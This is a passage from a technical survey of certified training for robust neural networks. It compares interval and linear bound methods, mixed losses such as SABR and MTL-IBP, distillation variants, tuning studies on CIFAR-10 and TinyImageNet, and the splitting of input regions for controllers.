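|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Even with a better verifier, CROWN training would not match IBP training here. PGD reduced the CROWN-trained network's accuracy to 84.3%, so no verifier could certify more than that, whereas IBP training reached 86.8%.

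The paradox depends on the size of the region. For changes of up to 0.1, the five bounds gave between 92.7% and 94.9% on the same architecture, with DeepZ slightly ahead of IBP. On a network with only dense layers, DeepZ reached 92.5%, CROWN 91.6% and IBP 89.5%. Some of the gaps at 0.3 may also be partly due to chance. IBP's reported 74.0% on the dense network was the best of ten random seeds, whose average of 70.7% was close to the 70.5% from a single run of CROWN-IBP.

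The result for hBox suggests a problem with optimisation. hBox bounds are never looser than interval bounds, so hBox can certify every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best possible weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as those for IBP, but gradient descent did not find them. This argument doesn't apply to CROWN, whose bounds can be looser than IBP's on some networks.

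### Jumps and curves in the loss

A network with one unit shows what can go wrong. Let f(x) = ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and require f ≥ 0.5. The property always holds, because f is never below 1. For a weight w between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input runs from w − 1 to w + 1, and the lower bounds on f are:

| Method | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| IBP | 1 |
| CROWN, w ≤ 0 | 1 |
| CROWN, w > 0 | w |
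| DeepZ | (1 + w²)/2 |

CROWN switches its lower line from slope 0 to slope 1 when w passes zero, so its bound drops from 1 to 0. At w = −0.01 the bound is flat, so its gradient doesn't show that a slight increase in w would make the proof fail. At w = 0.01, following the gradient would raise w to 0.5, although lowering w by 0.01 would be enough to prove the property.

DeepZ's bound is continuous but curved. It is lowest at w = 0, where its gradient is zero, so training gets almost no signal where improvement is most needed.

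Jovanović and colleagues call the two properties continuity and sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, they shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction. The bound then becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ, and the sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, whose bounds are piecewise linear in δ. For CROWN and DeepZ with three hidden layers of M units, their formula gives up to 18M³, or 18 million when M is 100. The actual function may be much simpler than this worst case. But high degrees allow many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

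hBox jumps for a different reason. If two units always have the same value, their difference is zero, but hBox treats them as independent while they can switch. Once both are always on, its bound on the difference suddenly becomes exact.

IBP is the only one of the five bounds that is both continuous and insensitive, which fits the results. But five bounds are too few to separate the effects of these properties, so Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test in which they loosened the intervals before each ReLU. In one version, they added a fixed margin of ω on each side, which keeps the bound continuous. In others, they added a margin that varies between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bound tighter but introduces jumps.

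With ω = 2, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST, and the sawtooth with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%. Accuracy fell to 68.0% with 100 times as many jumps, and to 11.3%, the level of a constant classifier, with 1,000 times as many. These sawtooth versions have about the same average margin, so the jumps probably caused the decline. With ω = 0.5, the number of jumps made little difference. A few jumps can therefore be worth accepting for a tighter bound, but many can make training fail.

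Repairing the linear bounds directly is difficult. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump at w = 0 but creates another where the unit switches off completely. Jovanović and colleagues tried a range of such modifications, and none outperformed IBP.

### How interval training removes its own slack

Jumps and curvature may explain why linear bounds train poorly, but not why such loose intervals train so well. Mao and colleagues explain this using their measure of tightness, the ratio of the exact output radius to the interval radius. In a ReLU network, a sufficiently small box around an input leaves every unit either on or off. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in layer k that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The tightness of each output is then the corresponding entry of

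|W_L D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁W₁|**1** divided by |W_L| D_{L−1} ⋯ D₁|W₁|**1**,

where **1** is a vector of ones. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact ratio for changes of up to 0.05, and 2.2% off at 0.1.

Before training, the ratio is tiny. For two random linear layers with 500 units between them, it is about 0.056. IBP training raises it towards 1, whereas PGD training barely changes it, as these results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network show:

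| Training and largest change | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Requiring interval bounds to be exact strongly restricts what the network can compute. For two linear layers, the bounds are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Suppose all weights are nonzero, raising input A raises outputs 1 and 2, and raising input B raises output 1. Then raising B must also raise output 2. With d inputs and d outputs, one can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs relating inputs to outputs, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

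Depth makes this restriction more severe. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers for changes of up to 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Widening a seven-layer network by up to 16 times kept raising this accuracy, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy only from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255, and slightly lowered it at 8/255.

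Tightness also grows with the size of the box used in the training loss, reaching 0.98 for the largest boxes. This box can be smaller than the input region, and methods that mix counterexamples with bounds take advantage of this.

Certification does not require such high tightness. COLT, which uses no interval bounds, reached 60.7% certified accuracy on the same four-layer architecture at 2/255, with a tightness of just 0.009. At 8/255 it reached 26.7%, less than IBP's 31.0%. Removing the slack therefore seems to help mainly for large regions.

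Training on linear bounds also adapts a network to those bounds. In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments at 0.3, CROWN certified 11.9% of images after PGD training and 70.2% after training on CROWN. Interval bounds certified at most 0.4% of images on the convolutional networks trained with CROWN or DeepZ. Linear bounds are also loose on IBP-trained networks. How tight a bound is on an ordinary network therefore poorly predicts how tight it will be after training on bounds. Both kinds of bound benefit from this adaptation, so it explains why looseness does little harm but doesn't explain why linear bounds do worse.

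### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and curvature are the obstacle, removing them should restore the advantage of tight bounds. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss L over small random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)], where each coordinate of e is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

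In the one-unit example, this turns CROWN's sudden drop at w = 0 into a gradual slope. The smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable if L does not grow too quickly. But σ needs tuning, because a small value leaves the slope almost as steep as the original drop and a large one flattens the whole loss.

A program can only estimate the average. Balauca and colleagues used two methods:

- PGPE compares the loss at θ + e and θ − e for many random e, and moves towards the lower values. It needs no gradients, but each step takes 256 loss evaluations in their main experiments.
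- RGS averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. This only doubles the computation, but it doesn't reliably smooth out jumps, because a gradient contains no information about a nearby jump.

They first trained three-layer networks with about 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The table gives certified accuracy, with the same strong verifier for every network.

| Data and largest change | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
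|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in all four settings. This supports the optimisation account, but part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse. PGPE estimates the gradient in only 128 random directions per step, which slows training. For the two larger regions, IBP with ordinary gradients remains the best method, and at 8/255 PGPE lowers CROWN's result. The PGPE runs also started from PGD-trained weights, so they differed in initialisation as well as smoothing.

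RGS made it possible to train five-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 281,000 weights, IBP reached 45.36%, CROWN 53.16% and CROWN with RGS 54.91%. CROWN alone was almost eight points ahead of IBP, and smoothing added less than two more. With 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34%, compared with 55.99% for IBP on a seven-layer network with 17.2 million. At 8/255, however, CROWN with RGS reached only 25.25% on the smaller five-layer network, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised this to 29.25%, barely above IBP.

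Balauca and colleagues suspect that too many ReLUs can switch when regions are large, so the network needs the stronger restriction that intervals impose. Smoothing therefore hasn't removed the paradox for large regions, where it is most pronounced.

Their reported times imply that training the smaller CIFAR-10 network with CROWN and RGS also took far more compute, about 350 GPU-hours compared with one for IBP. CROWN itself accounts for most of the 350 hours, and the usual seven-layer network required too much compute to train this way.

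### Evidence from better-tuned and recurrent networks

CROWN-IBP is cheap enough for the seven-layer network, so it gives a fairer comparison at that scale. Kaulen and colleagues tuned it and IBP with the same search budget. For each method, this table shows the configuration with the higher certified accuracy of the two they list:

| Data and largest change | IBP, ordinary / certified | CROWN-IBP, ordinary / certified |
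|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% / 55.99% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% / 35.35% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% / 21.60% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52% / 94.00% | 97.94% / 93.25% |

The only large difference is at 2/255, where the tighter bound does better on both measures. The best settings at 2/255 also kept more weight on the linear bound at the end of training, while those at 8/255 kept almost none. The figures are somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common, but they did this for both methods. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that newer methods lose much of their apparent advantage once the older ones are well tuned.

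Both kinds of bound have limits that better optimisation cannot remove. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no network with one hidden layer can classify certain simple data sets with interval proofs, although such networks can approximate any continuous function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network whose interval bounds are exact. With linear bounds, this also holds for convex piecewise linear functions of one input. But for max(x, y), which has two inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot be exact, however the network is built. For example, if max(x, y) is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs range from −1 to 1, CROWN gives an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum is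 1.

In recurrent networks, the best choice also depends on the architecture. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* shows that interval bounds lose no precision from repeating steps when each step multiplies every state coordinate separately by a non-negative factor, as in Mamba, though they can still lose precision within each step. If a step instead rotates the state, interval bounds become too loose because they ignore cancellation between positive and negative terms. In one example without new input, the true state shrinks to 0.85 times its size at each step, while the interval radius grows by a factor of about 1.2. Bounding each rotating pair of coordinates with a disk avoids this growth.

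### Which bound to train on

For a large network or a large region, IBP is a sensible starting point because it needs little compute and trains reliably. For small regions, CROWN-IBP is worth trying, with β kept above zero at the end of training. For a network as small as the drone controller, which has about 2,600 weights, full CROWN is an option and even PGPE may be practical.

All the comparisons of feedforward networks above use image classifiers, so they don't show whether a controller's region counts as small. The share of ReLUs that can switch within the region is a better guide than the region's width. If few can switch, the network is almost linear there, and linear bounds keep cancellations that intervals lose. If many can switch, the results at large radii favour intervals. For a small controller, it is easy to train with both and compare them across several random seeds.

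Training and the final proof can use different bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that tighter bounds are preferred for verification, even though training usually relies on IBP. A fair comparison should test every trained network with the same strong verifier and also with interval bounds, since CROWN alone can fail to prove most of the properties that an IBP-trained network satisfies.

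## Mixing counterexamples with bounds

Networks trained on PGD's counterexamples are fairly accurate, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Training on interval bounds gives networks that can be verified but are much less accurate. The loss at PGD's counterexamples can be well below the worst-case loss, and the interval loss can be far above it, so the leading methods train on a loss between the two. They use intervals for the upper end because tighter bounds are usually harder to train on.

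### Averaging the losses or shrinking the box

The simplest construction is MTL-IBP, by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. For each example, a program searches the region for a point with a high loss, propagates intervals through the network for the whole region, and trains on

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss at the point found).

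Setting α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP. The name refers to multi-task learning, with resistance to attacks and provable robustness as the two tasks.

SABR, by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, computes intervals over only a small part of the region. For a region with centre c and radius r, and a fraction λ between 0 and 1, a training step goes as follows:

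1. Run PGD over the whole region to find a point x*.
2. Move each coordinate of x* to the nearest value between c − (1 − λ)r and c + (1 − λ)r.
3. Build a box of radius λr around the result. Step 2 ensures that this box lies inside the region, and it still contains x*.
4. Propagate intervals through the network for this small box and train on the resulting loss.

Here λ plays the role of α. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the point PGD found, and at λ = 1 it covers the whole region. If r differs between coordinates, as in the drone's boxes, the same steps apply to each coordinate separately.

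Both methods require computation for the search as well as the intervals. According to Melis and colleagues, a batch with M search steps takes about M + 2 times as long as in ordinary training, compared with 2 times for IBP. With eight steps, that is 10 times as long, and with one step, 3 times.

De Palma and colleagues also propose two variants of MTL-IBP. CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the network's outputs instead of the losses. For each score difference, it computes α × (interval bound) + (1 − α) × (value at the point found), and then it computes the loss once from the results. Exp-IBP multiplies the interval-bound loss, raised to the power α, by the loss at the point found, raised to the power 1 − α. It suits losses that are always positive, such as cross-entropy. With a property loss clipped at zero, the product is zero whenever the search finds no violation.

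### What the mixing weight does

The small network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) satisfies f ≤ 2.5 on the square. Suppose the search finds (1, 0), where f reaches its maximum of 2. The interval bound for the whole square is 4, so CC-IBP's blended estimate is 2 + 2α.

With λ = 0.25, SABR moves the centre to (0.75, 0) and bounds f for x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.25 to 0.25. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at most 1.25 there, so the bound is 2.5. In general, the bound is 2 + 2λ, which equals CC-IBP's estimate when λ = α. The table gives the estimates and the clipped losses for "f ≤ 2.5".

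| α or λ | Estimate of the maximum (CC-IBP, SABR) | Loss (CC-IBP, SABR) | Loss (MTL-IBP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For λ up to 0.25, CC-IBP and SABR do not change this network, which is correct because the property already holds. At λ = 0.5, SABR's loss reaches zero only once both output weights have fallen from 1 to about 0.83, and at λ = 1 they must fall to 0.625.

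MTL-IBP behaves differently with a clipped loss. Its loss is positive for every α above zero, because the interval bound of 4 exceeds the limit, and it reaches zero only when the weights reach 0.625. A smaller α weakens the interval term relative to the prediction loss but does not change the weights at which that term becomes zero.

For image classifiers, useful values of α can be small because the interval loss can be large. If the cross-entropy is 0.5 at the counterexample and 20 when computed from the interval bounds, MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.695, more than a quarter of which comes from the interval term. Exp-IBP gives only 0.519 with the same α and needs an α of about 0.1 to reach a similar value.

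These numbers fit the best settings that De Palma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. For changes of up to 2/255, the best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, about 0.01 for CC-IBP and about 0.1 for Exp-IBP. For changes of up to 8/255, it was around 0.5 for all three.

De Palma and colleagues found that the best α for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR is often not the one that brings the training loss closest to the worst-case loss. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran a verifier on 100 of them, for 15 seconds per score difference, to get a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss. They then compared networks by the sum of ordinary loss and verifier loss. At 2/255 the better training losses lay above the verifier's bound, and at 8/255 they lay below it. An accurate estimate of the worst case is therefore not necessarily the best thing to train on, perhaps because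 training also has to make the network easy to verify.

De Palma and colleagues argue that the exact formula of a loss matters less than whether a single parameter can move it continuously from the search loss to the interval loss. They call this property expressivity, and SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP all have it. When they tuned all four carefully on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the results were fairly similar.

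### Why a verifier has to supply the guarantee

None of these mixed losses is a sound bound on the worst case. If PGD on the small network gets stuck at (−0.6, 0.2), where f = 0, CC-IBP with α = 0.25 estimates the maximum of f as 1, and SABR with λ = 0.25 estimates it as 0.1. Both estimates are below 1.95, so the false property "f ≤ 1.95" appears to hold, although f reaches 2. MTL-IBP can also underestimate the worst case. With α = 0.01, its clipped loss is 0.0205, less than half the worst-case loss of 0.05.

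Common refinements weaken the connection further. Kaulen and colleagues describe SABR's ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the interval limits by a constant below 1 before each activation. Other training runs search a larger region than the property specifies, so even the search loss is no longer an under-approximation.

A low training loss therefore proves nothing, and any guarantee must come from a verifier that checks the finished network. Interval bounds are usually too weak for this check. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and checked them with three verifiers. At λ = 1, the verifiers gave nearly the same certified accuracy. As λ fell, the share of images that intervals could certify dropped quickly, even though training had used intervals. With the strongest verifier, certified accuracy first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and then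 fell when λ was too small.

The state of the ReLUs helps explain this pattern. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Müller and colleagues trained for changes of up to 2/255, the share of ReLUs that could switch within the region was 1.18% after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after PGD training. A strong verifier can work through the cases when a few per cent of the units can switch, but not when two thirds can. SABR also kept 35.9% of the units active at a typical image, close to the 36.5% for PGD training and well above the 26.2% for IBP, so more of the network contributed to its predictions than after IBP training.

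Shrinking the box also narrows the intervals more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove that when a ReLU's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they are in trained networks, halving the width of its input interval more than halves the average width of its output interval.

The choice of verifier can change the reported result by more than the choice of training method. De Palma and colleagues certified 63.24% of the test images for one MTL-IBP network at 2/255 with a strong verifier. Kaulen and colleagues quote 51.35% for the same network with interval and linear bounds alone. At 8/255 the corresponding figures are 35.44% and 34.64%. Verification can also take longer than training. Melis and colleagues report about 7 hours of training and 72 hours of certification for their own method at 2/255.

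### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same architecture. The student is supposed to inherit the teacher's accuracy, while the interval term keeps the student verifiable.

CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the two networks at their last hidden layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's value for unit i on the unchanged image, hᵢ the student's value at the counterexample, and lᵢ and uᵢ the student's interval limits. The method blends the limits as CC-IBP does, and adds to the CC-IBP loss

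β × Σᵢ max( ((1 − α)hᵢ + αlᵢ − tᵢ)², ((1 − α)hᵢ + αuᵢ − tᵢ)² ).

The penalty is small only if both blended limits are close to the teacher's value. β is 5 divided by the number of units in the layer.

The results for CC-DIST are averages over six training runs per method. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 63.51% with CC-IBP to 64.43% with CC-DIST, and ordinary accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59%. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 26.45% to 27.61% and ordinary accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for any of these gains. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy hardly changed (34.89% and 35.05%).

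AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, is simpler. It replaces the search loss in MTL-IBP with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the unchanged image ‖ student at the counterexample) + α × (interval loss).

This loss has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's class probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, widening the gap between the student's score for the correct class and its other scores always lowers the loss, but with the teacher's probabilities the best gap is finite. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and another class 5%, the divergence is lowest when the gap between those two classes is log 18, or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

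They report these results on CIFAR-10, taking the figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP from *CTBENCH*:

| Training | 2/255, ordinary | 2/255, certified | 8/255, ordinary | 8/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

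At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 9 percentage points higher than IBP's, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is nearly 12 points higher. But most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from mixing, since MTL-IBP already achieves 8.4 of the 9 points. At 8/255, all five methods have certified accuracies within 0.6 points of each other.

Melis and colleagues also ran CC-DIST in their own setup, with the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. CC-DIST averaged 64.43% in its original setup, so much of this gap probably comes from the settings and the teacher. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow it.

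### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Settings can affect results more than the choice of method, so a comparison is fair only if every method receives the same tuning effort. Most methods can also trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so when a paper reports one network per method, the comparison depends on which trade-off each network represents.

Kaulen and colleagues addressed both problems for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method they looked for the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network they found beats on one measure without being worse on the other. They trained the usual seven-layer network and used a search program to set the learning rate, the schedules, the regularisation, the size of the training region, the PGD settings and each method's own parameters.

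The program fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies from the settings, then tries the settings expected to extend the front most. Each method received 100 trials from each of three random starts, or 300 training runs per benchmark. During the search, interval and linear bounds provided an estimate of certified accuracy that took little compute. A strong verifier then checked selected networks from the front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

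The table shows the ordinary / certified accuracy, in per cent, of the networks at both ends of each front and one from the middle. The MTL-IBP front on TinyImageNet had only two networks.

| Data and largest change | Method | Highest ordinary | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
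| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
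| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

For the two smaller radii, mixing clearly helps even after the older methods have been tuned. SABR does best when ordinary accuracy is the priority, and MTL-IBP does best when certified accuracy is. On CIFAR-10, however, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by only 0.12 points.

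At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP produce the networks with the highest ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better when certified accuracy has priority, though all the differences are modest.

### How much of the progress was tuning

SABR gained most from the new settings. On TinyImageNet, its ordinary accuracy rose from 30.58% in *CTBENCH* to 40.61%, and its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% to 28.86%. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy rose from 67.60% to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94%. Kaulen and colleagues blame the lower scores for IBP and CROWN-IBP on the decision in later work to drop the ordinary loss from the mixture. The final weight κ on the ordinary loss is between about 0.46 and 0.93 in eight of the nine IBP networks in the table, and about 0.18 in the ninth.

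Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely risen, from 34.97% for Shi and colleagues' IBP network in 2021 to 35.84% for AD-CERT in 2026. Ordinary accuracy rose more, from 48.94% to 53.69%, but IBP with better settings reaches 52.59%, with 35.09% certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, retuned IBP and AD-CERT also have similar certified accuracy, at 94.00% and 93.98%.

The stall may be specific to ReLU networks. SortNet is an architecture whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. It reached 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy at 8/255, although it does worse than the mixed methods at 2/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

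The retuned results also weaken the claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw across three random seeds. AD-CERT's leads over retuned MTL-IBP are both within that threshold, at 0.47 points for 2/255 and 0.10 for 8/255. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT has 40.06% ordinary and 28.19% certified accuracy. Retuned SABR is better on both measures, and retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points higher certified accuracy.

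Distillation may still help. Melis and colleagues did little tuning, and the same 300 trials might improve AD-CERT too. At 8/255 they also trained three networks per method, and AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP, with a much smaller spread. The case for CC-DIST is stronger because it rests on repeated runs against CC-IBP. On TinyImageNet, CC-DIST also has about 1.8 points more ordinary accuracy than retuned SABR at similar certified accuracy. None of these studies compared distillation with the older methods under equal search budgets.

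Almost all these figures also overstate how well the networks would do on new images, because the settings were tuned on the test images. To measure this effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and tested only the final networks on the test images. The resulting fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 for all four methods, and almost everywhere at 8/255, though part of the drop could come from training on fewer images. Each trial also used a single training run, so a setting could reach the front by luck. When they retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures.

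Tuning on the test set inflates the estimate of how often a verifier will prove the network robust around other images. The certificates themselves remain valid, because a proof of robustness around a particular test image holds however the settings were chosen.

### An order for tuning

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in each accuracy was due to each setting. Their results, and the settings they found, suggest the following order for SABR and MTL-IBP:

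1. Set aside validation data and decide how much ordinary accuracy the application can give up. Without this decision, there is no single best network to look for.
2. Tune α or λ, on a logarithmic scale. At 2/255, the networks in the table used α between 0.001 and 0.002, or λ between 0.012 and 0.029. At 8/255, α was between about 0.2 and 0.5 and λ between 0.3 and 0.5. The search allowed only values from 0.001 to 0.5, and several networks ended up at one of these limits, so it is worth trying values beyond them.
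3. Adjust the sizes of the two regions. Training on bounds for a region up to 1.8 times the required size sometimes helped. At 2/255, the best networks also searched for counterexamples over a region 1.9 to 2.9 times the required size.
4. Adjust the number and size of the PGD steps. These mattered particularly for SABR.
5. Lengthen the warm-up and the ramp-up. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP networks trained for four or five epochs on the ordinary loss, where earlier work used at most one, and then enlarged the region over about half of the 160 epochs. On TinyImageNet, SABR did better with a shorter ramp-up.
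6. Tune the learning rate, its decay and the regularisation weights, then return to α or λ, because the settings interact.

When good published values exist for the other settings, varying only α is a reasonable first pass. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α this way for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and obtained fronts competitive with those from the full search, although the full search did better at 2/255.

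If computation is limited, they recommend shortening the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of trials. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds per image identified nearly the same best settings as a limit of 1,000 seconds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. The longer limit can then be used to verify the final network, and training with several seeds will show whether its advantage is larger than the variation between seeds.

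## Splitting a large region during training

Certified training on images uses a small region around each image. For a controller, one region may cover the whole operating range, such as every angle and speed a pendulum can reach. Bounds over a region that large are usually too loose to train on. A program can cut the region into smaller boxes and bound the worst-case loss on each. The worst-case loss over the region is the largest worst-case loss on any box, so the property holds everywhere if the bound is at most zero on every box.

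### Cutting the square into strips

The interval bound on f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the whole square is 4. Suppose we split the range of x₂ to divide the square into strips of width s. In the strip where x₂ runs from a to a + s, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + a + s and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 − a, so the interval bound is their sum, 2 + s, in every strip. Linear bounds vary from strip to strip, so the table gives the highest linear bound across the strips.

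| Strips along x₂ | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 2.22 |

Four strips are therefore enough to prove "f ≤ 2.5" with either bound. But intervals cannot prove the true property "f ≤ 2" with any number of strips, because their upper bound, 2 + s, is always above 2. A property that holds with a small margin needs narrow strips, and one that holds with no margin may be impossible to prove by splitting.

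Cutting along x₁ alone doesn't tighten the interval bound. The rightmost box still contains (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of which brings one of the two hidden units to its maximum of 2, so the box's bound stays at 4. Linear bounds improve with these cuts, to 2.67 for the half with x₁ ≥ 0 and 2.4 for the quarter with x₁ ≥ 0.5. The best coordinate to cut therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network.

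Splitting during training also reduces the harm that loose bounds do to the network. To prove "f ≤ 2.5" with a single interval bound, training has to lower both output weights from 1 to 0.625. With two strips, they only need to fall to about 0.83, and with four they can stay at 1.

### How the number of boxes grows

Cutting each of d coordinates into k parts produces kᵈ boxes. To see how many a proof can need, suppose a network adds up m copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs. Its maximum is 2m. To prove that its output is at most 2.5m with interval bounds, the boxes at the right-hand edge must have an average width of at most 0.5 along the m coordinates that play the role of x₂. This takes at least 4ᵐ boxes, however one arranges them:

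| Inputs | Boxes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion |

As with random sampling, extra inputs that the network ignores do no harm, provided the program avoids cutting coordinates that don't tighten the bound.

The simplest rule is to halve a box along every coordinate at once whenever the bound fails on it. Davydov (2025) uses this rule in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, which trains a controller with interval bounds so that any two trajectories of the controlled system approach each other. Each split makes 4 boxes for the paper's inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, but would make 256 for a system with eight. Cutting along one coordinate at a time makes only two boxes.

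### Abstraction-refinement training on ACAS Xu

An early method that cuts one coordinate at a time is ART, short for abstraction refinement-guided training, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*. It keeps a list of boxes that together cover the region, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute a sound upper bound on the property loss for each box, and add up the bounds.
2. Stop if this sum is zero and the prediction loss is low enough.
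3. Otherwise, update the weights to reduce the sum and the prediction loss together.
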